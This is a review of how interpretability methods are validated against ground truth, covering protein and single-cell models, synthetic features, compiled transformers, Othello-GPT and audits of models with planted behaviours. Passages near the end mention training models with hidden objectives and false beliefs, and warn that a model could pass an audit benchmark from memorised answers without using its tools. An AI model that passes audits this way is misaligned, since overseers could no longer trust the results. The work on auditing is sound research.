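The comparison between the two F1 scores is not perfectly controlled, because the label sets cover overlapping but different groups of proteins (99 for Swiss-Prot, 393 for DSSP). The check on individual false positives avoids this problem. In that check, nearly all of the apparent helix errors are correct detections. Missing labels explain most of the apparent strand errors, but 39% are still errors under the DSSP labels.

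Boltz-1 and AlphaFold can also predict different structures for the same protein, so the team ran DSSP on Boltz-1's predictions as well. This raised the helix score by 0.06 to 0.08, far too little to explain the gap with Swiss-Prot. The increase suggests that in some of the remaining "errors", the probe matches Boltz-1's prediction, which differs from AlphaFold's.

The same probes showed a difference between Boltz-1's trunk and its diffusion module. From the last trunk layer to the last diffusion layer tested, scores for helix, strand and coil changed by at most 0.02. The score for signal peptides (short tags that direct a protein to its destination) fell from 0.76 to 0.35, and the score for amino acid identity fell from 1.00 to 0.66. Missing labels can't explain the fall for amino acids, because the identity of every residue is known. Jedryszek and colleagues point out that the diffusion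 module may still use this information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Complete labels don't show what a model uses. The team added each probe's direction to the trunk's output for 97 test proteins and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. The helix direction raised the share of helix in the predicted structures by 3.9 percentage points, and the coil direction raised the share of coil by 6.1. The strand probe identified strands well on the same proteins, with an F1 of 0.78 and a precision of 0.93, but adding its direction left the share of strand unchanged and turned some helix into coil. Adding the strand direction at 12 earlier layers also failed to raise the share of strand.

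Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that they edited the wrong representation. A strand forms by pairing with another strand, and Boltz-1 keeps a separate representation for pairs of residues. In the trunk, information flows from this pair representation to the one they edited, but not back. Other researchers have produced paired strands in Boltz-1 by editing the pair representation.

Deleting the helix or coil direction changed Boltz-1's predicted structures very little. The model may still use the information, though, because nonlinear classifiers could partly recover the labels even after a more thorough deletion.

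The study also compared probes with SAE latents at the trunk's output. The probes beat the best single latent by 0.12 to 0.32 in F1, with 0.85 against 0.73 for helix and 0.82 against 0.51 for strand. A probe trained on all of the SAE's latents together recovered about 97% of the original probe's score, so the information was still there but spread over several latents.

Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes where labels exist, and that SAEs are most useful for suggesting features nobody has labelled. This is a problem for biology as a testbed, because researchers can't use existing annotations to score an SAE on the task it is best suited for.

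### Important latents with no label

Even in the best layer of *InterPLM*, about three quarters of the latents matched no Swiss-Prot concept. Researchers often leave such latents out of their analyses. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, traced the effects of only 30 latents per layer, chosen for the quality of their annotations.

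Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed this selection by switching off each of the 4,065 regularly active latents in layer 5 of Geneformer, one at a time, in 20 cells. Whenever this changed a latent in one of three later layers strongly and consistently enough, Kendiukhov counted an edge between the two latents. This produced 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per latent, and 72 latents had more than 1,000 each. Eight of the 20 latents with the most edges, called hubs, matched nothing in the three databases Kendiukhov searched.

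Kendiukhov overstates the result by describing the map as dominated by unannotated hubs. About 46% of all 4,065 latents had no annotation, so a random set of 20 would contain about nine unannotated latents. Hubs are therefore no more likely than other latents to lack a label. Still, the earlier selection rule would have excluded 8 of the 20 most connected latents. The result comes from one layer of one model, and tests on more cells could change which latents count as hubs.

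The unlabelled hubs could represent biology that the databases don't yet contain. The case of TMEM68 makes this plausible, but a missing database entry is weak evidence of a discovery. In the earlier tracing study, 98.7% of the gene pairs extracted from the circuits were absent from curated databases. According to the paper, these pairs come from genes that tend to be active together, so they may not be new regulatory relationships.

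The SAE may also have split up the activations badly. On synthetic data with realistic feature frequencies, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs, the type Kendiukhov used, missed more than half of the true features. A latent that mixes several features might match no single gene set. It might also become a hub, since switching it off would disturb everything that depends on any of those features.

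The hubs could instead be technical artefacts. Geneformer receives each cell's genes in order of activity, so a latent could track a gene's place in that order, or how much genetic material the experimenters captured from the cell. A latent active on many genes would also tend to have more edges than one active on few, whatever it represents.

In the earlier atlas of Geneformer's latents, Kendiukhov looked for signs that the unlabelled ones are biological. Between 95% and 98.5% of them belonged to groups of latents that tend to be active together and include labelled ones. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which covered nearly all latents, so almost any latent would have met this criterion. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and concludes only that most unlabelled latents are not random noise.

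Only 2–3% of the unlabelled latents formed clusters based on shared genes, and one of these clusters consisted of ribosomal proteins. Ribosomes are among the best-studied structures in biology, so here the labelling procedure probably missed something already known.

### Labels computed from structure

DSSP labels solve the open-world problem for helices and strands. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, by Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, extends this approach to unnamed shapes. It uses the same small ESM-2 model as *InterPLM* and takes its protein structures from AlphaFold.

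The team computed 44 numbers for a window of 21 residues around each residue, describing the bending and twisting of the chain, its contacts and, roughly, its amino acids. They then trained a classifier for each latent to predict from these numbers where the latent is active. A latent counted as annotated if its classifier did significantly better than it did on shuffled data. They compared the results with labels from InterPro, a database that combines several sources of information on protein families and domains.

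| Layer | Latents annotated by InterPro, residue by residue | Latents annotated by geometry | Share of the geometric annotations that are strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 42.0% | 84.4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 92.8% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 67.7% | 94.5% | 1.6% |

Coverage above 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because most geometric annotations predict their latents poorly. The last column counts the annotations that score above 0.6 on new proteins, measured by area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A typical latent is active on about 1% of residues, so guessing scores about 0.01, and a classifier can beat that significantly while still predicting the latent poorly. Between 82% and 95% of the geometric annotations scored below 0.3. The comparison with InterPro also favours geometry, because a classifier that can freely combine 44 numbers is far more flexible than a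 fixed label.

The strong annotations add detail. For example, four latents in layer 4 share the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each is active on a different part of the domain, and the geometric method distinguishes them. By the team's measure, the method could separate 59% to 78% of the latents that shared a label, depending on the layer.

Geometry can also be used to describe latents on proteins that have no database labels. The team applied the classifiers to proteins from environmental samples, many of them from unknown microbes. On these proteins, only 2% to 4% of the latents had a median score above 0.5.

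A protein structure shows the shape around a residue but not necessarily what the residue does. Finding out what His130 does in TMEM68 required mutating it and measuring the result. The structures are also predicted by another model, which the team acknowledges could make the method circular. They checked a few cases against structures determined by experiment.

### Simulated cells

Researchers can avoid missing labels by simulating the biology. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, generated artificial gene-activity data in stages. The simulation started with hidden variables that represented a cell's core programmes, then modified them with batch effects (differences caused by the experiment) and factors specific to each cell type. The modified variables determined the activity of each gene. Schuster trained autoencoders, networks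 that compress data and reconstruct it, on the simulated gene activity, then trained SAEs on the compressed representations.

The SAEs recovered gene activity and the variables directly behind it almost perfectly. No individual latent represented the original core programmes, and the SAEs were no better at recovering known variables than principal component analysis and other standard techniques. By comparing each latent's direction with those of the genes, Schuster also recovered 75% to 95% of the connections and non-connections between genes and the variables directly behind them, depending on the cut-off.

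Because the core programmes are known exactly, Schuster could check whether the autoencoders had learned them. Linear regression on the compressed representations was best at recovering variables close to the genes and worst at recovering the core programmes. So part of the failure came from the autoencoders rather than the SAEs. Kendiukhov could not separate the model's failures from the SAE's as cleanly for Geneformer.

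In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) brought simulation closer to current models. They simulated cells with 128 genes, specifying in full which genes regulate which. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million of these cells, added a second network that predicts the effects of perturbations, and trained the combined model on simulated experiments that perturbed each gene in turn.

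They then applied an attribution method, which traces a prediction back through the network and scores each input's contribution to it. For every pair of genes, they measured how much the perturbed gene contributed to the predicted activity of the other, and compared these scores with the true regulatory network. As a control, they repeated the analysis on networks with random weights.

In a simulation, researchers can also hide part of the truth to see what they would have concluded from an incomplete database. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran their comparison with both complete and limited knowledge of the regulatory network. Their conclusions depended strongly on the choice of reference, baseline and random control.

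Even a simulation doesn't show how a trained network makes its predictions. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours", and a network trained on simulated cells may likewise represent gene regulation in a form nobody has thought to look for. It may also have learned the regulation badly. The combined model could usually identify which gene had been perturbed, but its average error over all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 of a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell. If an attribution method misses a true regulatory link in such a model, it may still be describing the model correctly.

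## Could the test be passed without the method working?

Circular validation makes a method look better than it is, because the method's results match the answer key for reasons unrelated to whether it works. Biological models are especially vulnerable to this because many of the annotations are derived from the same sequences the models are trained on. Missing labels have the opposite effect and make a working method look worse than it is.

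### Annotations copied between similar sequences

Biologists have studied only a tiny fraction of proteins in the laboratory. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that fewer than 300,000 microbial proteins have a curated enzyme classification, out of an estimated 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Databases fill many of the gaps by inference. If a new protein's sequence closely resembles a known enzyme's, curators or software copy the enzyme's annotation to it.

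Protein language models also learn which sequences resemble each other. A latent that responds to a family of similar sequences will therefore match an annotation copied across that family, even if some members have lost the function. The latent may well be a real feature of the model, so the SAE may have worked. But the match gives no independent evidence that the latent represents the function rather than sequence similarity.

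Hu and colleagues' results show how well sequence similarity alone can predict an enzyme's class. They used 4,868 microbial enzymes from Swiss-Prot, divided into 161 classes, and predicted the class of each from the SAE latents of ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. They compared this with BLASTp, a standard program that searches for similar sequences without a neural network. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was correct on 974 test proteins.

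| Basis for the prediction | Correct class |
| --- | --- |
| Which three-residue strings the protein contains | 57.3% |
| The most similar training protein, found by BLASTp | 80.5% |
| Which 64 latents are most active | 78.9% |
| The same, plus how active every latent is | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no similar training protein for 123 of the test proteins, and these count as errors. On the other 851, it was right about 92% of the time. Those proteins are a poor test of the latents, because copying from a relative already gives the answer. The 123 without a detectable relative are more informative, and for 62.1% of them the correct class was among the top five guesses based on the latents. (These figures may not be exact. The paper's accuracies for different levels of similarity are too low to be consistent with its overall accuracy.)

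The usual remedy is a homology split, which keeps related proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) further trained a protein model on annotated active, binding and conserved sites. To check whether related proteins in both sets explained the results, the researchers removed every training protein with more than 30% sequence similarity to a test protein over most of its length. This removed 131,440 of 423,885 proteins, but performance stayed about the same.

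A homology split doesn't help if the test labels were themselves copied from other proteins. Gene Ontology gives each annotation an evidence code that distinguishes laboratory assays from inferences based on sequence, so researchers can restrict a test to experimental evidence, though this leaves far fewer labels. They can also use annotations added after the model was trained, as with TMEM68, but these still need experimental evidence because databases keep copying old annotations.

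### Matches found by searching

An SAE has thousands of latents, and some will match an annotation by luck. Suppose that 10,420 latents mean nothing, and that each is active on 2 random proteins out of 1,000. Some concept is also present in 2 of the 1,000. A latent that hits one of these two proteins has a precision and recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. The chance that a given latent hits at least one is

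$$1 - \frac{998}{1000}\times\frac{997}{999} \approx 0.0040.$$

About 42 of the 10,420 latents would therefore reach an F1 of 0.5. If the researcher tests those 42 on another 1,000 proteins, where the concept is equally rare, only about 0.2 of them would reach 0.5 again on average. This is why Simon and Zou picked matches on one half of their data and counted them on the other.

Held-out data reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. With 100 concepts as rare as this one, there would be about 4,200 lucky matches in the first set and 17 in the second, so a researcher also has to compare the number of surviving matches with the number expected by chance. The proteins in one set also must not be close relatives of those in the other. Real latents respond to sequence, so one that matches a concept by luck in one protein will probably be active on that protein's relatives too.

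The choice of test proteins can also affect what a score means. For annotation methods that produce a continuous score, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* selects each latent's proteins from those that activate it most. A good score then shows that the method can predict where the latent is active in these proteins, but not that the latent is inactive in others.

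Two methods can also agree by chance. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* switched off latents in Geneformer and recorded which later latents changed. It compared these with a list of later latents that tend to be active together with earlier ones. The list includes nearly every latent in the layer, so most of the affected latents would be on it by chance. Between 91% and 95% of them were, which the paper treats as validation of both methods.

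| Layers | Affected latents that are on the list | All 4,608 latents that are on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

Latents picked at random would have agreed with the list about as often. The paper's comparison with CRISPRi experiments is a better test. In that comparison, the circuits predicted the direction of an effect correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

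Researchers sometimes select the experiment as well as the match. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) asked whether latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained are easier to interpret. For each latent, they gave a language model five stretches of protein, four of which activated the latent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. A first comparison of the most and least stable latents found no difference. They then tested latents that are active less often, where other data had suggested an effect. In this group, 9 of 17 stable latents passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. Jedryszek and Crook disclose how they chose this group, but the result needs repeating on latents chosen without knowledge of the earlier data.

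### Simpler explanations for a match

Even a match that isn't due to luck can have a simpler cause than the one a researcher has in mind. The scGPT and Geneformer papers both present attention as a way to find which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this claim using CRISPRi data from more than 640,000 cells. If strong attention between two genes reflects regulation, turning one of them down should tend to change the other's expression.

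For each gene that experimenters had turned down, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes in several ways and measured how well each ranking picked out the ones whose activity changed.

| How the other genes are ranked | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Geneformer's attention between the two genes | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| Variance of the other gene's activity | 0.881 |
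| Variance, average activity and share of missing readings, combined | 0.895 |

Variance ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene experimenters turned down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It presumably works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Adding attention to the three simple measures lowered the AUROC by 0.0004. The test covered 559,720 gene pairs, enough to detect an improvement of 0.005.

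The paper's title says that attention captures co-expression (genes being active together), but the evidence for this is mixed. Attention did clearly better than correlation in retinal cells (0.747 against 0.658) and worse when experimenters turned genes up instead of down (0.55 against 0.65), so it is more than a copy of the correlations. Simple measures did better than attention in the retinal cells, where variance alone reached 0.866. Kendiukhov acknowledges that predicting which genes change is different from finding direct regulation, since a change can pass through several genes.

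Choosing the layer by its score could have hidden this result. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 in advance, based on separate data from brain tissue. Layer 15 later scored best of the 18 layers in cross-validation, with an AUROC of 0.743 and a small advantage over correlation, but that advantage reversed in the experiments that turned genes up.

Networks with random weights provide another baseline. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random transformers can get explanation scores close to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. *LAMBDA* applied the same control to DNA models, using a simple classifier to distinguish the DNA of phages (viruses that infect bacteria) from bacterial DNA. It scored the classifier by the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.951 with activations from the trained Nucleotide Transformer and 0.583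 with activations from a random-weight version. For GENERanno, a model trained on microbial DNA, the scores were 0.979 with trained weights and 0.418 with random ones. The classifier could therefore reach more than half of its Nucleotide Transformer score even when the model had learned nothing.

Some of the models' performance could come from the proportions of the four DNA letters, which differ between genomes. To test this, the team shuffled the letters within each sequence, which keeps the proportions but destroys the order. The models then scored between 0 and 0.13, so letter proportions explain little of their performance.

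For protein latents, the simplest explanation is often the identity of an amino acid. In Jedryszek and Crook's odd-one-out test, the language model was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, where guessing would give 20%. A rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3%, and it passed 16 of the 17 latents that the language model passed. In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the others, the language model was right 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

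Passing this test is therefore little evidence that a latent represents anything beyond an amino acid. Simon and Zou found hundreds of amino-acid latents after shuffling ESM-2's weights, so many of an SAE's latents could pass the test even if the network had learned no biology.

The test could have had an even cruder shortcut. The four genuine examples are centred on a residue that strongly activates the latent. If Jedryszek and Crook had highlighted random positions in the fifth example, a program given only the highlight positions would have identified it 80.4% of the time. They instead copied the highlight pattern from another genuine example, which reduced the program's success rate to 20.4%.

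### The tree of life in Evo 2

Goodfire found that Evo 2's activations for different species lie along a curved surface, and that distances along this surface track evolutionary distance. The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them in the tree of life. Evo 2 was never trained on such a tree, so the match seems to show that the model learned evolutionary relationships from DNA.

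The main objection is that related species have similar DNA, so a network that only gives similar activations to similar DNA would produce much the same match. For example, one-hot encoding represents each DNA letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Two sequences that differ at $k$ positions are $\sqrt{2k}$ apart. If species A differs from B at 20 positions and from C at 200, the distances are about 6.3 and 20. The encoding correctly places C further from A, although it only copies the letters. Finding the pattern in a few dimensions doesn't answer the objection, because even a random projection onto enough dimensions roughly preserves distances.

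Goodfire tried to separate ancestry from sequence similarity by averaging activations over many parts of each genome, which rules out a letter-by-letter comparison like the one above. However, the averages can still reflect properties of the whole genome that tend to be similar in related species, such as the share of G and C or the frequency of short strings.

The best reply is that the pattern is compact and orderly, as we would expect if Evo 2 used it to make predictions. This is only weak evidence, because similarity between genomes could produce an orderly pattern in a model that never uses it. A fairer test would build one tree from Evo 2's activations and another from short-string frequencies, and check which is closer to the accepted tree. To test for use, researchers could move a genome's activations along the surface and see whether Evo 2 starts to predict DNA typical of another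 group of species.

Results from protein models, though not about Evo 2, support some caution. A model can evidently predict sequences well without representing the evolutionary tree, and can represent evolutionary distance without making much use of it. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*, found that existing protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they were good at predicting hidden residues and contacts. A model the team trained on 3,000 known trees did better. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* examined models that take a set of aligned, related sequences as input, and reached the conclusion in its title after testing them on thousands of protein families.

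### When the labeller has seen the answers

Language models now write many of the descriptions of latents, and they may have already learned the facts that researchers use to check those descriptions. The research organisation Biohub (2026) released the model ESMC in May 2026, and its dataset *ESMC SAE Features* describes 16,384 of the model's latents. A group of AI agents wrote the descriptions from each latent's activity on Swiss-Prot proteins, and Hu and colleagues identify the agents' model as GPT-5. An agent that recognises a family of enzymes can describe what the enzymes do from memory, even if the latent responds to something else they share.

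Hu and colleagues used these descriptions to explain their predictions for Swiss-Prot enzymes. The description of the most informative latent for hydrolases, for example, mentions the arrangement of residues that many hydrolases use to carry out their reactions. The descriptions came from Swiss-Prot in the first place, yet Hu and colleagues see such matches as support for their approach. Their accuracy figures don't depend on the descriptions. The hydrolase latent by itself also removes little of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase, at most about 5% by their measure of information.

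Some of the descriptions are so broad they would be hard to refute. One latent is active on about 51 million of the 208 million proteins Biohub checked, and its description covers collagen repeats, helices that cross membranes, and stretches rich in proline or glycine. Another description, that the latent peaks at every seventh residue along coiled coils (helices wound around each other), is much easier to test. A researcher could check it on proteins the agents never saw.

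Jedryszek and Crook ran a check of this kind on the 17 latents that had passed their odd-one-out test. A language model had described each latent after seeing examples with up to six nearby Swiss-Prot annotations. They split each description into a claim about which amino acids activate the latent and a claim about their context, such as a binding site. They tested the context claim only against other residues of the same type, so that a latent couldn't pass just by responding to the right amino acid.

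One latent, for example, is supposed to detect the histidine in a three-residue pattern found in kinases, a large group of enzymes. About half of the histidines that activate it are in this pattern, compared with roughly 1 in 200 of all histidines in the data, a 114-fold enrichment. The enrichment would have been 4,516-fold if Jedryszek and Crook had used all residues as the baseline instead of only histidines.

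All 17 claims about amino acids held, which is unsurprising because the language model had seen the highlighted residues. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held. To check whether the annotations shown to the language model had caused this success, Jedryszek and Crook rescored the claims without the proteins it had seen, and every verdict stayed the same.

They then removed every protein that had supplied an example for the latent, whether or not the language model had seen it. Two context claims became untestable and a third failed, so 8 of 14 still passed. One of the untestable claims was about the kinase latent, which was now active on only two residues. Its description may still be right, but the remaining data can't confirm it.

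Even this check isn't fully independent. Relatives of the removed proteins can remain in the data, and the labels for helices and strands came from structures that Boltz-1 itself predicted. Such labels are suitable for testing what Boltz-1 represents but not for confirming claims about real proteins.

### A test on someone else's genomes

In *LAMBDA*, another team tested Goodfire's prophage latent more independently, choosing both the genomes and the scoring. The 80 bacterial genomes contained 386 verified prophages and had not been used to label the latent. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.636, close to the trained classifier's 0.680. The best conventional tool scored about 0.79, higher than both uses of Evo 2.

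LAMBDA applies a clustering step to the latent's signal before scoring it, so the result measures the latent and this step together. The answer key is also incomplete. The DNA models flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages, and in a manual review the team judged 22 to be probable prophages and another 92 to be possible ones. The published scores are therefore probably a little too low, but most of the 305 detections shouldn't count as discoveries.

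### Shared assumptions in the other testbeds

SynthSAEBench assumes, as SAEs do, that features are linear. Researchers who doubt this assumption could build their own synthetic data, for example with curved features, and withhold the details from SAE designers until the designs are fixed.

InterpBench's training relies on swapping activations between inputs, and so does ACDC, which ranked first on the benchmark. The test may therefore favour methods that define a component's role the way the training does. Researchers could check whether ACDC keeps its lead on Tracr's compiled models, which involve no such training.

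Board-game models avoid most of these problems, because the rules determine the labels and no language model or sequence database is involved. The choice of properties can still be a problem, since some, such as whether a player still has a queen, are uninformative. Researchers can limit this risk by fixing the list before they train any SAEs and reporting the random network's score for every property. They can also ask someone who hasn't seen the latents to write the list, since it is easy to think of properties that a favoured method happens to detect.

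With planted objectives, the people who choose the behaviours often build the tools too. Anthropic, for instance, developed its auditing agent on the same game the agent later won. Designers may also tend to plant the kinds of behaviour they already know how to look for. The original game's objective and AuditBench's 14 behaviours are now public, so a language model trained after their publication may have descriptions of them in its training data and could guess the answer without using its tools. To avoid this, one group could plant new behaviours and keep them secret until another group has finished building its tools and completed its investigation.

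## What each testbed costs to build, run and score

Every testbed has four costs: making the model, making the answer key, running the method and judging what it found. If one group plants a behaviour and a separate group looks for it, someone has to pay both. The table compares one project for each kind of testbed.

| Project | Model | Answer key | Running the method | Judging the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
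| Synthetic features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | None needed | Comes with the data | 15–20 minutes per SAE on one H100, a data-centre GPU | Automatic |
| Compiled circuits with trained weights, Gupta and colleagues | Usually 1–8 hours per network on one workstation GPU | A program for each task | Little, since the networks are tiny | Automatic |
| Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues | One small network, 20 million games | The rules of the game | Little, since the network is small | Automatic |
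| Planted habits, Szablewski and colleagues | 61 trained and 96 distilled models | One description per habit, plus checks on every model | 3,840 generated texts per model for one steering test | 240 guesses per model for activation oracles, each graded by language models |
| Single-cell circuits, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* | Free to download | Free to download | 14.8 hours on Apple computers | Automatic where labels exist |

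### Making the model

Compiling a RASP program into a transformer requires no training, but making the weights more natural, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench, usually takes 1 to 8 hours per network. At that rate, all 86 networks would take between 86 and about 690 hours on one GPU.

A single program can supply many networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents six handwritten programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and uses Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks from each. Four programs sort the list and two count duplicates. The 600 networks are useful for checking whether a method gives consistent results, but they contain only six different algorithms to find.

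Othello-GPT is also cheap to train. Its eight layers, with 512 activations per position, add up to about 25 million parameters, and its 20 million games contain at most 1.2 billion moves. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the games takes about

$$6 \times (2.5 \times 10^{7}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{17}$$

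operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in about half an hour.

Each planted model can be made with little training because it starts from a finished language model, but a fair test needs many of them. The amount of training also depends on how realistic it is. Szablewski and colleagues used 378,301 examples to teach OLMo false beliefs about cakes through integrated training, which repeats a whole stage of the model's development. Their other six methods used between 960 and 13,504. Integrated training is also possible only if the developer has published the original training data.

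Distillation produced a difficult test with less computing power. Activation oracles identified the habit 6.0% of the time in students distilled from teachers that had extra training on preference pairs, compared with 10.8% in the integrated models. A benchmark designer with little computing power can therefore include hard cases.

Biological models take far more computation to train, but the tester doesn't have to train them. Anyone can now download the trained Evo 2 model, for example. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), which describes an attempt to reproduce Goodfire's tree-of-life result, puts Evo 2's training data at more than 9 trillion letters of DNA and RNA. By the same rule of thumb, training the largest version, with 40 billion parameters, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 12 million times as many as one pass through the Othello games.

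Testers can also choose a model size that fits their hardware. The smallest ESM-2 has 8 million parameters, fewer than Othello-GPT. The Geneformer version used for circuit tracing has 316 million. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 needs a GPU with at least 40 gigabytes of memory.

### Making the answer key

Board games and synthetic data come with their labels, but for a compiled transformer somebody has to write the program in an unfamiliar language.

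In *TracrBench* (2024), Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to have language models write the programs. They chose 121 simple algorithms, such as replacing each item in a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 49 of them, and people wrote the other 72.

Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 20 of the programs as examples in a prompt and tested several models on the remaining 101 tasks. To count as correct, a program had to run without errors, give the right output on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's built-in validator, compile into weights, and give the right output again as a transformer. GPT-4-turbo did best, writing 57 correct programs with up to five attempts at each. Most of its successes were on short programs. It solved 96% of the tasks in Python, so the algorithms weren't the obstacle.

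Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models. The 2024 result is a poor guide to what they could do, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the problem to shrink. Their procedure started each attempt from scratch, whereas a current coding agent could read the error messages and revise its program until it passed. A person would still have to check the Python function that supplies the correct outputs, because an agent that wrote both the function and the RASP program could make the same mistake in both, and the program would pass.

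Other software can produce programs without a language model. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents a tool that builds programs in C-RASP, a relative of RASP, from positive and negative examples. Synthesis and verification together took at most 300 seconds per task. Researchers have also generated large numbers of RASP programs by combining basic operations at random, but Thurnherr and Scheurer object that these programs are often hard to understand and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

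Even when the program a network implements is known, researchers need more labels to score written explanations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) annotated 163 components in 84 InterpBench networks by hand. They traced each component to the variable it computes in the program, assigned it one of five general roles, and wrote a short description of what it does.

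The answer key for a planted habit may be a single sentence, but researchers still have to check that each model learned the habit and shows it only where intended. Szablewski and colleagues gave each of their 157 models 435 prompts on the relevant topic and 1,000 general ones. A language model had to judge the roughly 225,000 responses, not counting the tests they used to adjust the training.

In biology, curators and experimenters have already produced the labels. The CRISPRi screen that the circuit-tracing study used as a check, for example, covers 643,413 cells and 2,023 genes whose expression experimenters reduced. These measurements are free to testers, but connecting them to a model can take more time than running the model.

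For example, the team that tried to reproduce the tree-of-life result had 4.5 days and one L40S GPU. Computing Evo 2's activations for 2,458 species of bacteria took about six hours. The team spent most of the first day just getting activations out of the model. The first dataset they tried identified species by codes that the evolutionary tree doesn't use, so they switched to another. They discovered that some species were missing from the tree only after the GPU had processed many genomes. A fault in how they stored results also silently spoiled some early runs.

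They found the same general pattern as Goodfire, but much weaker. After they fitted a ten-dimensional projection to match evolutionary distance, the correlation was 0.50, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. Goodfire also used a harder test, measuring its correlation on groups of species left out of the fitting. The team suspects that much of the gap comes from the choice of species, which Goodfire hadn't specified. The model and the tree are free, but settling the question would take another round of work.

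### Running the method

SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE, so a researcher could compare five designs, with five training runs of each, in about 6 to 8 hours on one H100. Repeated runs matter because SAEs trained in the same way can get different scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEBench's scores on language models vary so much that small improvements are hard to detect, which means researchers need more runs.

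Kendiukhov traced circuits in two biological models, Geneformer and scGPT, working alone and without external funding. The study used 80,191 forward passes (single runs of a model on one input) and produced 96,892 edges. One experiment on scGPT took 37 minutes, while a similar number of passes through Geneformer took more than three hours.

These times are low partly because Kendiukhov tested only 30 latents per layer, each in 200 cells. The 30 latents in Geneformer's first layer took 150 minutes, or 5 minutes each. At that rate, testing all 4,608 latents in the layer would take 16 days. Kendiukhov's later map of layer 5 covered every regularly active latent, but with only 20 cells and three later layers. Limited computing can therefore affect a study's conclusions, because the study may have to choose between testing a few well-labelled latents thoroughly and testing all of them with less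 data.

Testing planted models takes more resources as the number of models and methods grows. For one steering test, Szablewski and colleagues generated 3,840 texts per model, had a language model make 80 guesses about the habit, and had another grade the guesses 240 times. They ran activation oracles on all the distilled students, but had the resources to run steering and the two lenses on only some. They also lacked the computing power to repeat training with reordered data for all three habits.

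### Judging the result

A short script can score a method by comparing latents with the state of a chessboard, or edges with a known circuit. An audit takes more work to score because an investigator has to use the method's output to make a guess about the model. AuditBench ran 896 investigations for each of its 13 set-ups, or 11,648 in total, which would be impractical with human investigators.

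Khan and colleagues tested how much of the work of explaining a circuit an AI agent can do. Their agent, HyVE, is given the circuit's components. For each one, it observes the activations, proposes a role, writes code to test the proposal, and tries again if the test fails. The best of four language models identified the general role of 79% of components. The written descriptions were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The agents' first proposals were usually reasonable, but the agents failed more often at testing them. GPT-5.4's code ran without errors only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

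Khan and colleagues had two language models grade each description against the human annotations and kept the lower grade. To check the grading, two people rated 68 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings agreed with the language models' grades with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So once an answer key exists, people need to check only a sample of the grades.

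Neither a person nor a language model has an answer key for an unlabelled latent in a protein model. An expert has to look at the proteins that activate the latent, find what they share and think of ways the obvious explanation could be wrong. Simon and Zou's SAEs had 10,240 latents for each of six layers. Even at only five minutes per latent, an expert would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to get through them all. This is why researchers use language models to write the descriptions.

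Some claims also need new laboratory experiments, as the one about His130 in TMEM68 did. An SAE can suggest thousands of such claims.

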